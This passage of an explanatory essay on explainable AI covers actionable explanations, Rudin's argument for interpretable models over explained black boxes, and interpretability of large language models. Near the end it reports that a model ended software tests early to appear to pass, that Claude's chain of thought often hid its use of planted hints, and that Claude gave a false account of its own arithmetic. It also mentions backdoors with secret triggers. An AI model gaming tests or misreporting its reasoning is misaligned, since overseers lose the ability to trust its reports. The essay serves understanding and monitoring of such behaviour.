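They propose recommending only changes that are also likely to improve repayment, which again requires some knowledge of causes. They also note that US credit bureaus offer simulators that show people how to change their scores, despite the fear of gaming. This suggests that the industry can tolerate some gaming, but not that gaming is harmless. Lenders could instead rely on features that are very hard to game, such as whether someone has ever missed a payment, but these leave people with no recourse.

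### Doctors and teachers who receive advice

Professionals who use a model's advice usually aren't trying to change its output. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with explanations. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a patient's drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Each looked at a mock-up of the system's screen and described what they would do with the information on it.

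From 737 quotations, the researchers identified 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. They sorted the actions into three groups:

- interactions with the system, such as opening a patient's record or requesting more information;
- actions outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a parent;
- changes of mind, such as understanding the model better, thinking of another treatment or deciding to ignore the system.

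Changes of mind were the most common, with 2,190 instances, compared with 270 actions outside the system and 200 interactions with it. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables in the model, said they would trust it more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

Much of the information people wanted had little to do with the model's reasoning. Only two of the 12 kinds directly concern how inputs relate to outputs. People most often mentioned material from trusted sources, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what their colleagues had done with its advice, and how to get help. One doctor said that a pain specialist rejecting a recommendation would mean more than a third-year resident rejecting it. Another wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes. A teacher who read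 that the system was 95% accurate wondered what would happen to the other 5%.

The catalogue gives designers reason to doubt that professionals mainly want a list of important features. But the study had only 14 participants, and it recorded what they said they would do with a static screen, not what they did at work. The counts also don't show whether these actions would be good ones. In Gagan Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, so "I would trust it more" is a useful result only if the system is trustworthy.

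### Developers who need to fix the model

Developers have the most power to act on an explanation, yet Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often discard the ones they generate. In their survey, 38% of respondents had trouble integrating explanations into their workflows.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers who study the inside of neural networks to judge their work by what it lets people do. They call such work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability research, such as better performance or safety. By "actions" they mean human decisions that nobody would have made without the insight. Work can be more or less actionable on two dimensions:

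- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and instructions that an engineer could carry out score high.
- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation with measured benefits.

The same dimensions apply to a loan letter. Unlike "Improve your finances," the advice "Bring your debt down, and apply again once the missed payment is no longer on your record" is concrete. The lender can partly validate this advice by looking up the score of 0.30, but fully validating it would require following applicants who took the advice and seeing how many got loans.

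Orgad and colleagues give examples that score high on both dimensions. In 2017, Koh and Liang estimated how individual training examples had affected a model, used the estimates to find mislabelled examples, and improved the model's accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used a similar technique to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data, and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the data. Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

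Orgad and colleagues respond to three kinds of critic. Some defend curiosity-driven work because nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Their own examples partly support these critics. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory without recommending any action, and others later built on this to edit what models had learned.

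Other critics think safety is the only goal that matters, and worry that interpretability research will also make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer to count both safety and performance as goals, which will not reassure these critics. A third group doubts that interpretability tools can beat simpler methods such as prompting. Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research lack evidence of this, and they want researchers to include the simpler methods in every comparison. This is their most useful reply, because such comparisons would settle the question.

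### Explanations that nobody can act on

Moshkovitz and colleagues go further, writing that explanations are valuable only if their recipients can understand them and act on them. They exempt research that aims at a scientific understanding of neural networks. The best argument for such a strict standard is that acting on an explanation provides an outside check on it. If an explanation attributes an error to part of a model, and a developer removes the error by changing that part, the explanation probably described something real. An explanation that nobody acts on can seem insightful for years without anyone finding out that it is wrong.

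The main argument against actionability is that people may deserve reasons even when they can't use them. Barocas and colleagues distinguish between justifying a decision and advising someone how to change it. Advice should concentrate on whatever is easiest to change, while a justification should give the facts that counted most against the applicant, which may be impossible to change. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that the actions they list don't reflect the main reasons for a decision.

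Advice alone can hide important facts about a model, as in Wachter and colleagues' example of law students. For two Black students with low predicted grades, the nearest case with an average prediction had a higher exam score and a different race. A method restricted to changes that people can make would leave out race, so the students would be advised only to get a higher exam score. They would not learn the most important fact about the model, which is that its predictions depend on race, and they might believe that the result had been under their control.

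The explanation that mentions race is actionable because the students could use it to contest the decision. An applicant can't do the same if their lender accurately records a missed payment from long ago, lawfully refuses everyone who has ever missed one, and hears no appeals. Mansi and colleagues would still count giving up on the lender, or coming to accept the refusal, as an action. But if every change of mind is an action, any explanation that someone understands is actionable, and the word adds nothing to "comprehensible".

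It seems better to keep the narrower meaning and accept that some good explanations don't give people anything they can act on. The applicant with the old missed payment is better off with the true reason than with advice that can't work. Where action is possible, the lender can give reasons and advice separately. The applicant in the loan table would learn that all three facts counted against them, and that clearing the missed payment and changing either of the other two would be enough for approval.

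## The case for interpretable models over explained black boxes

The lender would have less to explain in its letters if staff and applicants could follow the model itself. Rudin argues that anyone who uses a model for high-stakes decisions should want this, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model is sometimes wrong.
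2. When the stakes are high, people can't trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong.
3. For most such problems, there is an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.
4. Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model.

### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

The first premise applies to a surrogate that predicts an output for every possible case. If the surrogate always agreed with the black box, the lender could discard the black box. For example, the three-condition rule reproduces all eight of the lender's decisions, so a lender that needs only decisions does not need the scores.

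But an explanation can also avoid errors by covering fewer cases. "The lender refuses everyone with a missed payment" is true of four rows of the loan table and makes no claim about the other four. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds rules like this for a credit model. One rule covers 700 people who had a poor risk estimate from an outside source and owed at least 73% of their credit limit, and the model predicted a high risk of default for all of them. The program looks for the rule with the fewest conditions that no past case contradicts, then for rules of similar length that cover more people. A new applicant could still be an exception, and the rules describe patterns in the model's predictions without showing how it calculates them. Even so, they are simple post-hoc explanations with no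 known errors, so the first premise is too broad.

Rudin also worries that an explanation can match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. A model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record without using race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could match most of the predictions with a rule about race. This would mislead the judge and the defendant about what the model does. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

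For the second premise, Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and people who don't know which tenth is wrong have no reason to trust any of it. But a lender that owns the model can find the errors by running the model on each applicant and comparing the result with the surrogate's. It can then withhold the explanation when the two disagree.

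That check isn't enough on its own, because applicants also use explanations to plan their next application, and the one-condition rule would mislead the refused applicant. The lender would have to check nearby cases too. With 23 yes-or-no features, there are 276 ways to change one or two of them, which a computer can check quickly. So a lender can often find the errors in an explanation's predictions and limit the harm. But these checks can't show that the model reaches its decisions the way the explanation describes, and an outsider with no access to the model can't run them.

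Rudin also says that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box. This doesn't follow, since a lender can measure how often its model predicts repayment correctly without explaining anything. Two other points in the paper are more convincing. First, people often have to combine a model's output with information it lacks. COMPAS's inputs, for instance, don't include the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know that can't adjust for it. Second, complicated inputs invite mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one.

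### Many models that fit equally well

The argument depends most on the third premise, because if an equally accurate interpretable model is available, there is little reason to use a black box, even one with a fairly reliable explanation. Rudin's theoretical case for this premise starts from Breiman's observation that very different models can predict equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

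Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss on the training data, $\hat{L}$, is within a chosen margin $\theta$ of the best model's:

$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat{L}(f)\le\hat{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the best model, and the loss can be the share of wrong predictions. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

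Suppose the scores in the loan table are also the true default rates, so that 10% of borrowers with none of the three facts default and 90% of those with all three do, and suppose all eight combinations are equally common. The lender's decisions, read as predictions of default, are then right 71.25% of the time, and no rule that uses only these three facts can do better. A scorecard that gives one point for each fact and refuses anyone with two or more is just as accurate. It differs from the lender's model only for people with a missed payment but neither of the other two facts, whom it approves and the lender refuses. Half of them default, so both decisions are equally accurate.

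There are 256 ways to assign "approve" or "refuse" to the eight combinations. Twelve of them have an accuracy within five percentage points of the best, which gives a Rashomon ratio of about 5%. Three of the twelve need only two conditions. One of these, "refuse if debt is high and time in the job is short", is right 67.5% of the time.

The set is this large because the outcomes are uncertain. If all borrowers in the combinations the lender refuses defaulted and all the others repaid, each wrong row would lower accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and only one of the 256 assignments would be within five points of the best.

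The scorecard's predictions differ from those of the lender's model on one row in eight, but it predicts default just as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, distinguishes between approximating an existing model, which generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and fitting noisy real outcomes, which generally does not. This is a good reason to look for a simple model of the data before a simple explanation of a black box.

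A large Rashomon set makes a simple and accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr imagine a family of 100,000 complex models and draw some at random to stand in for the simple ones. If 1% of the family are good, drawing 526 models is enough to be 99% sure that the best simple model will do nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They admit that nobody chooses simple models this way. Real simple models might all lie in a part of the family where none are good. The result also applies to real simple models if every complex model has a simple one close to it and small changes to a model change its loss only slightly.

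The models that will do well on future cases are the set that matters most, but nobody can measure that set. The researchers suggest that if quite different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on a data set, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search for an interpretable model is worth the effort.

### Why noise favours simple models

In machine learning, noise means that cases with the same features can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with identical files may not both repay, because one of them later loses a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace how noise leads to simpler models:

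1. Noise makes a model's measured errors more variable. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.09. If random mistakes flip 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 26% and its variance to 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this gap when they test on data they have set aside, and switch to a simpler family of models. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the best depth for a decision tree went down.
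4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models are good, so there is a better chance of finding one that is simpler still. The researchers showed this growth in the Rashomon ratio on 19 data sets, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

Between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are reportedly wrong or random, so the effect should be common.

The main qualification concerns the amount of data. The second step relies on a bound that limits how far a good model's true error, $L$, can exceed its training error:

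$$L(f)-\hat{L}(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the good models, $|R|$ is the number of good models, $n$ is the number of training cases, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. More noise raises $\sigma^2$, but having a hundred times as many cases makes the second term a tenth as large. A bank with millions of records can therefore use a more complex model than a hospital with a few hundred patients, even if their data are equally noisy.

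Semenova, Chen and colleagues aimed to show that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, not to prove it for every case. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin goes further, saying that several results now show simple models matching complex ones "under very general conditions" when the data are noisy.

### Reoffending and credit

The best-known practical comparison involves COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduces CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list. It minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty, here 0.005, for each rule, so an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the cases. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any extension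 of a partial list could reach. If it has already found a list with a lower total, it discards the partial list and all its extensions. A completed search therefore proves that no better list exists.

One such list, for the Florida records that ProPublica had analysed, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Across ten test sets, lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. Random forests and the other algorithms the researchers tried did no better.

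COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, though, because Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie with COMPAS therefore shows that there was no gain from keeping the model secret, and the tie with random forests is better evidence about complexity. The rule lists were not obviously fairer. They never used race, even when it was available, but like COMPAS they produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues point to the Black defendants' lower ages and longer records in these data. They claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model.

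A second comparison comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 features each, and asked entrants to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University instead built a model that people could follow throughout because, as *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains, each of the 23 features already made sense to people. The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments, estimates risk from each group, and combines the ten estimates.

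Chen and colleagues later compared this model with others on the same data:

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Duke's additive model | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Best neural network | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

Results varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the top four models are effectively tied. All the models in the table used features that the Duke team had divided into ranges. XGBoost scored only 70.9% on the original features, so preparing the data well made more difference than choosing a complex model. The people who ran the comparison had also designed the top-scoring model, and Rudin has warned that researchers often tune their own methods more carefully than the alternatives.

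IBM's entry was much simpler, with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports its accuracy as 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. IBM's entry came first in a test where data scientists had to predict each model's output, with 70% of the score for accuracy and 30% for speed. There is therefore a trade-off when the explanation has to fit in two lines. The difference of two percentage points amounts to about 200 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applications, and whether that is acceptable depends on the lender.

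Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman considered only linear models and the decision trees that a 1984 algorithm could find. Computers can now search for the best small tree, and additive models can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model can't. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The claim that simplicity and accuracy don't trade off is much easier to defend for a model that fills a sheet of paper than for one with only two rules.

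Rudin also revives an objection that Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) raised when Breiman's paper came out. Hoadley had found that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same credit data. Breiman treated this result as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

Interpretability can even raise accuracy. Rudin's team used records going back to the 1880s to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, and found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. A benchmark that compares algorithms on a fixed data set does not measure this benefit.

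### Images, text and large tables

Rudin's theory gives no such assurance for problems with little noise, which she says include image recognition and language. A photograph of a chair, for example, shows a chair no matter how many times someone labels it. Complex neural networks dominate both fields, and no known small model performs nearly as well.

Designers of interpretable image models therefore keep a large network and make only its last steps readable. Rudin's group built networks that identify a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network weights the similarities and adds them up to choose the species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The similarities are part of the model's calculation, so they are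 better evidence of how it works than a saliency map is. But a deep network still produces them, and a reader can't see why it scores two patches as similar.

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network estimates named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and a second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. A person can correct a wrong estimate and see the prediction change. On bird photographs, the best version was about 80% accurate, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. It did at least as well as the ordinary network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

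Such models originally needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Oikarinen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023 and reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, about four percentage points below the standard network they started from. Leakage is a harder problem. It occurs when the estimate for "wing colour", for example, also carries other information that helps predict the species, so it no longer represents only wing colour. Researchers were still working on ways to measure and prevent leakage in 2025. In August 2026, Rudin said that students were still developing a new interpretability framework for computer vision.

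Rudin's case is strongest for tables, but newer models are challenging it there too. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given the training rows of a new table, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Later that year, TabPFN-2.5 extended the approach to tables with 50,000 rows. On TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 data sets, plain linear models ranked near the bottom. Additive models of the kind Rudin recommends did better but still ranked below the leading black boxes.

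These results count against any claim that simple models are generally as accurate as complex ones on tabular data. They less clearly contradict Rudin's narrower claim about noisy data, where complex networks, in Rudin's words, "haven't made a dent". In a ranking, a win by a tenth of a point counts the same as a win by ten points, and the benchmarks mix noisy datasets with less noisy ones. If Rudin is right, the large gains should come mainly from the less noisy datasets, and the accuracy gaps between simple and complex models in lending or criminal justice should be very small. A bank can test this by running both kinds of model on its own records.

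### Positions in 2026

Rudin still disputes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. INFORMS (2026), reporting on Rudin's keynote at its conference that year, summarises Rudin's view that the trade-off is "often simply wrong". But in the AIhub interview, Rudin accepts black boxes in some settings, including low-stakes work, such as advertising, and work that a person can check and correct afterwards, such as outlining organs in medical scans. Rudin also says that researchers have "no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody has worked out what interpretability would mean for them.

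The 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which Rudin co-signed, also favors interpretable models where they are feasible, but says that there is no known way to build an interpretable language model and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin wrote in the 2018 paper that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. That claim was easier to defend when such applications mostly used tabular data.

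The conclusion that organisations should use interpretable models therefore holds for many decisions based on noisy tabular data, but elsewhere it has to be argued case by case. The 2018 paper proposed two rules that would allow for these differences. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The second would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

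The second rule seems more workable, because anyone with the data can check a reported accuracy, while no company can prove that an interpretable model doesn't exist. It would also apply where the first has no effect. For example, a lender that used a language model to read applications would have to publish a scorecard's accuracy on the same applicants.

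## Explanations of large language models

A large language model is a neural network with billions of learned numbers, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating. A lender could give it an applicant's letters and bank statements and ask for a decision with a page of reasons, but would then have far more to explain than with the loan table.

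Most of the methods described so far explain a single score. A language model that writes a page of reasons makes a separate prediction for each of hundreds of tokens. For a 400-word application and a 300-word reply, feature attributions for every word of the reply would take 120,000 numbers, not counting the effects of the reply's earlier words on its later ones. No one can read an explanation directly from the model's billions of learned numbers, and researchers don't yet know how to build an interpretable model that does the same job.

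People can ask a language model to explain its decisions, which they could not do with earlier black boxes. The expert system MYCIN could also explain itself, because its programmers had connected its explanations to a record of the rules it had used. A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the explanation matches how it reached the decision. Researchers can study the computations inside the model, or study what it writes about itself and test whether that is true.

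### Turning activations into features

Research on a model's internals starts with its activations, the numbers that its units, or neurons, produce as it processes a text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain that a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The suspected reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

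Suppose one layer of the lender's language model has only two neurons, but has to represent a missed payment (M), high debt (D) and a short time in the job (S). It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| S | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning, but each direction does. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find such directions, which researchers call features. (These features are inside the model, unlike the input features of the loan table.) In its simplest form it works like this:

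1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, $x$.
2. Multiply $x$ by a set of weights for each feature and replace negative results with zero: $a = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x)$. There are usually many more features than neurons.
3. Try to rebuild the original activations from the features: $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a$.
4. Adjust both sets of weights to minimise $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i$. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each text with only a few of them.
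5. Look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and give it a label based on what they have in common.

If a letter mentions only high debt, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. An encoder that has learned the three directions computes −0.5 for M, 1 for D and −0.5 for S. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only high debt, which is correct. But if the letter mentions both high debt and a short time in the job, each gets a value of only 0.5. If it mentions all three facts, as the refused applicant's would, the activations cancel out and every feature is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that barely interfere with one another.

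The labels researchers give to features are a weak point. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought that a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, responded to sums ending in 5. It actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Testing every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 let them correct the label, but researchers can't test every possible refusal or expression of doubt.

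Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve, but found none.

### Tracing causes from feature to feature

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to find this out. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with something easier to read:

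1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder". It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs put out from what goes into them, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, a kind of surrogate.
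3. For the prompt under study, add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and copy the original's attention patterns. The outputs now match exactly.
4. Draw a graph with the words of the prompt at one end, the possible next tokens at the other, and the active features and error nodes in between. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activity of $s$ times the weight of the connection.
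5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
6. Suppress or activate some of the features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The evidence of fidelity comes from step 6, since the error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 3. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a saliency map offers, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and got the answer the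 explanation predicted.

### How much the graphs account for

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they had found a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model without error nodes on a small research model with 18 layers. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones where it was at least 80% confident. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed only through readable features, and the rest passed through at least one error node. The share was 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial paths. These figures don't measure how much of a commercial model's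 behaviour people understand, which would be much lower.

The researchers can choose how much of a graph to keep, which is the same choice between fidelity and simplicity that the lender has with its rules. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, they reported the following:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
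| 27 | 58% |

Even without pruning, the graphs would be incomplete, because they take the attention patterns as given. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it chose option B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model sometimes answers a question because something has switched off its tendency to decline.

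The replacement model may also reach the same result as the original model through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

Other laboratories have taken up the method. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations collaborated on replications and extensions, according to Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons and found the resulting descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. If that holds up, researchers can do without the transcoder,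 which takes a lot of compute to train and may not work like the original. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they had selected neurons only by how active they were. Even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret if each neuron has several meanings.

Interest in neurons has returned. In November, Neuronpedia (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Sparse autoencoders also remain in use. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early work on a version averaged over a whole conversation turn, which might suit long outputs better than a separate description of each token.

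### Practical tests and basic research

Steering means controlling a model by turning its features up or down, which should work well if features are the concepts the model uses. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways to control models. According to Orgad and colleagues, it found that prompting and fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) often outperformed interpretability methods. A developer who wants a model to write more formally, for example, may do better by asking it to than by adjusting its features.

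This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends features mainly as a means of control. It is less relevant to whether the features are real. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. When they activated the features for a different word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The features clearly affected the output, even if a written request would have been simpler. Researchers are also trying to choose features better. A preliminary note in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

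In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues, among others, argued that researchers should judge interpretability by demonstrable results and not by understanding alone. Practical tests would also show whether findings carry over to ordinary use. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models' internals examine a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long texts. A circuit that explains why a model produced the word "Austin" may do little to explain how it wrote a page of reasons for refusing a loan.

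Nanda has also argued for basic research, writing on Neuronpedia with Jack Lindsey and Tom McGrath. They compare language models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without anybody programming them. On this view, studying models is more like biology than engineering, and descriptive work may have to come before useful applications. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes. Better prompts can't answer some questions about a model. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, testers who don't know the phrase could run it for a long time without finding out.

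The two positions are compatible if researchers say whether they are claiming that a tool is useful or explaining how a model works. If they claim a tool is useful, they should compare it with the best simple alternative, as in AxBench. An explanation of how a model works doesn't need to outperform prompting, but it should predict what happens when someone changes the model's internals, as the Dallas graph did.

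### The model's own account

For a refused applicant, an account in the model's own words is simpler than a graph, almost certainly easier to understand, and more likely to suggest something the applicant can do. The lender can ask for two plain sentences, and the applicant can ask what a word means or what to do next, much as Moore and Paris wanted from expert systems. A graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Most methods for studying the inside of a model also need access to its learned numbers, which companies often keep private. However, the model's own account may not match how it reached its decision, and advice based on a false account may not work.

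Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was around 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

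A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use what it has written, so this text might be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested its faithfulness by slipping a hint about the answer into a question. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its chain of thought mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

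The experiment is convincing because the researchers added the hint themselves and could see the answer change, so they knew the cause without looking inside the model. But it tests only one kind of cause, which a model trained on worked solutions might be especially likely to leave out of its explanation, since people writing solutions don't normally mention that someone gave them the answer.

A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that sometimes ended software tests early to make its work appear to have passed. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also had access to the chain of thought caught 95%.

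### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They object that tests which rely on tricking a model, or on catching errors in its reasoning, will stop finding anything as models improve, whether or not the explanations become more faithful. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases:

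1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar person from the same data set who differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for this second person. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether the guesses were right.

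Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A value of 1 means the explanations make the predictions perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make the predictions worse.

Six rows of the loan table differ from the refused applicant's row by one or two facts, and the lender refuses the applicants in four of them. An observer who knows only that this applicant was refused might predict refusal every time and be right in 4 of the 6 cases. With the one-condition rule, "refuse if there is a missed payment", the observer would be right in 5, so the gain is (5/6 − 4/6) ÷ (1 − 4/6) = 0.5. With the three-condition rule, the observer would be right in all 6, so the gain is 1.

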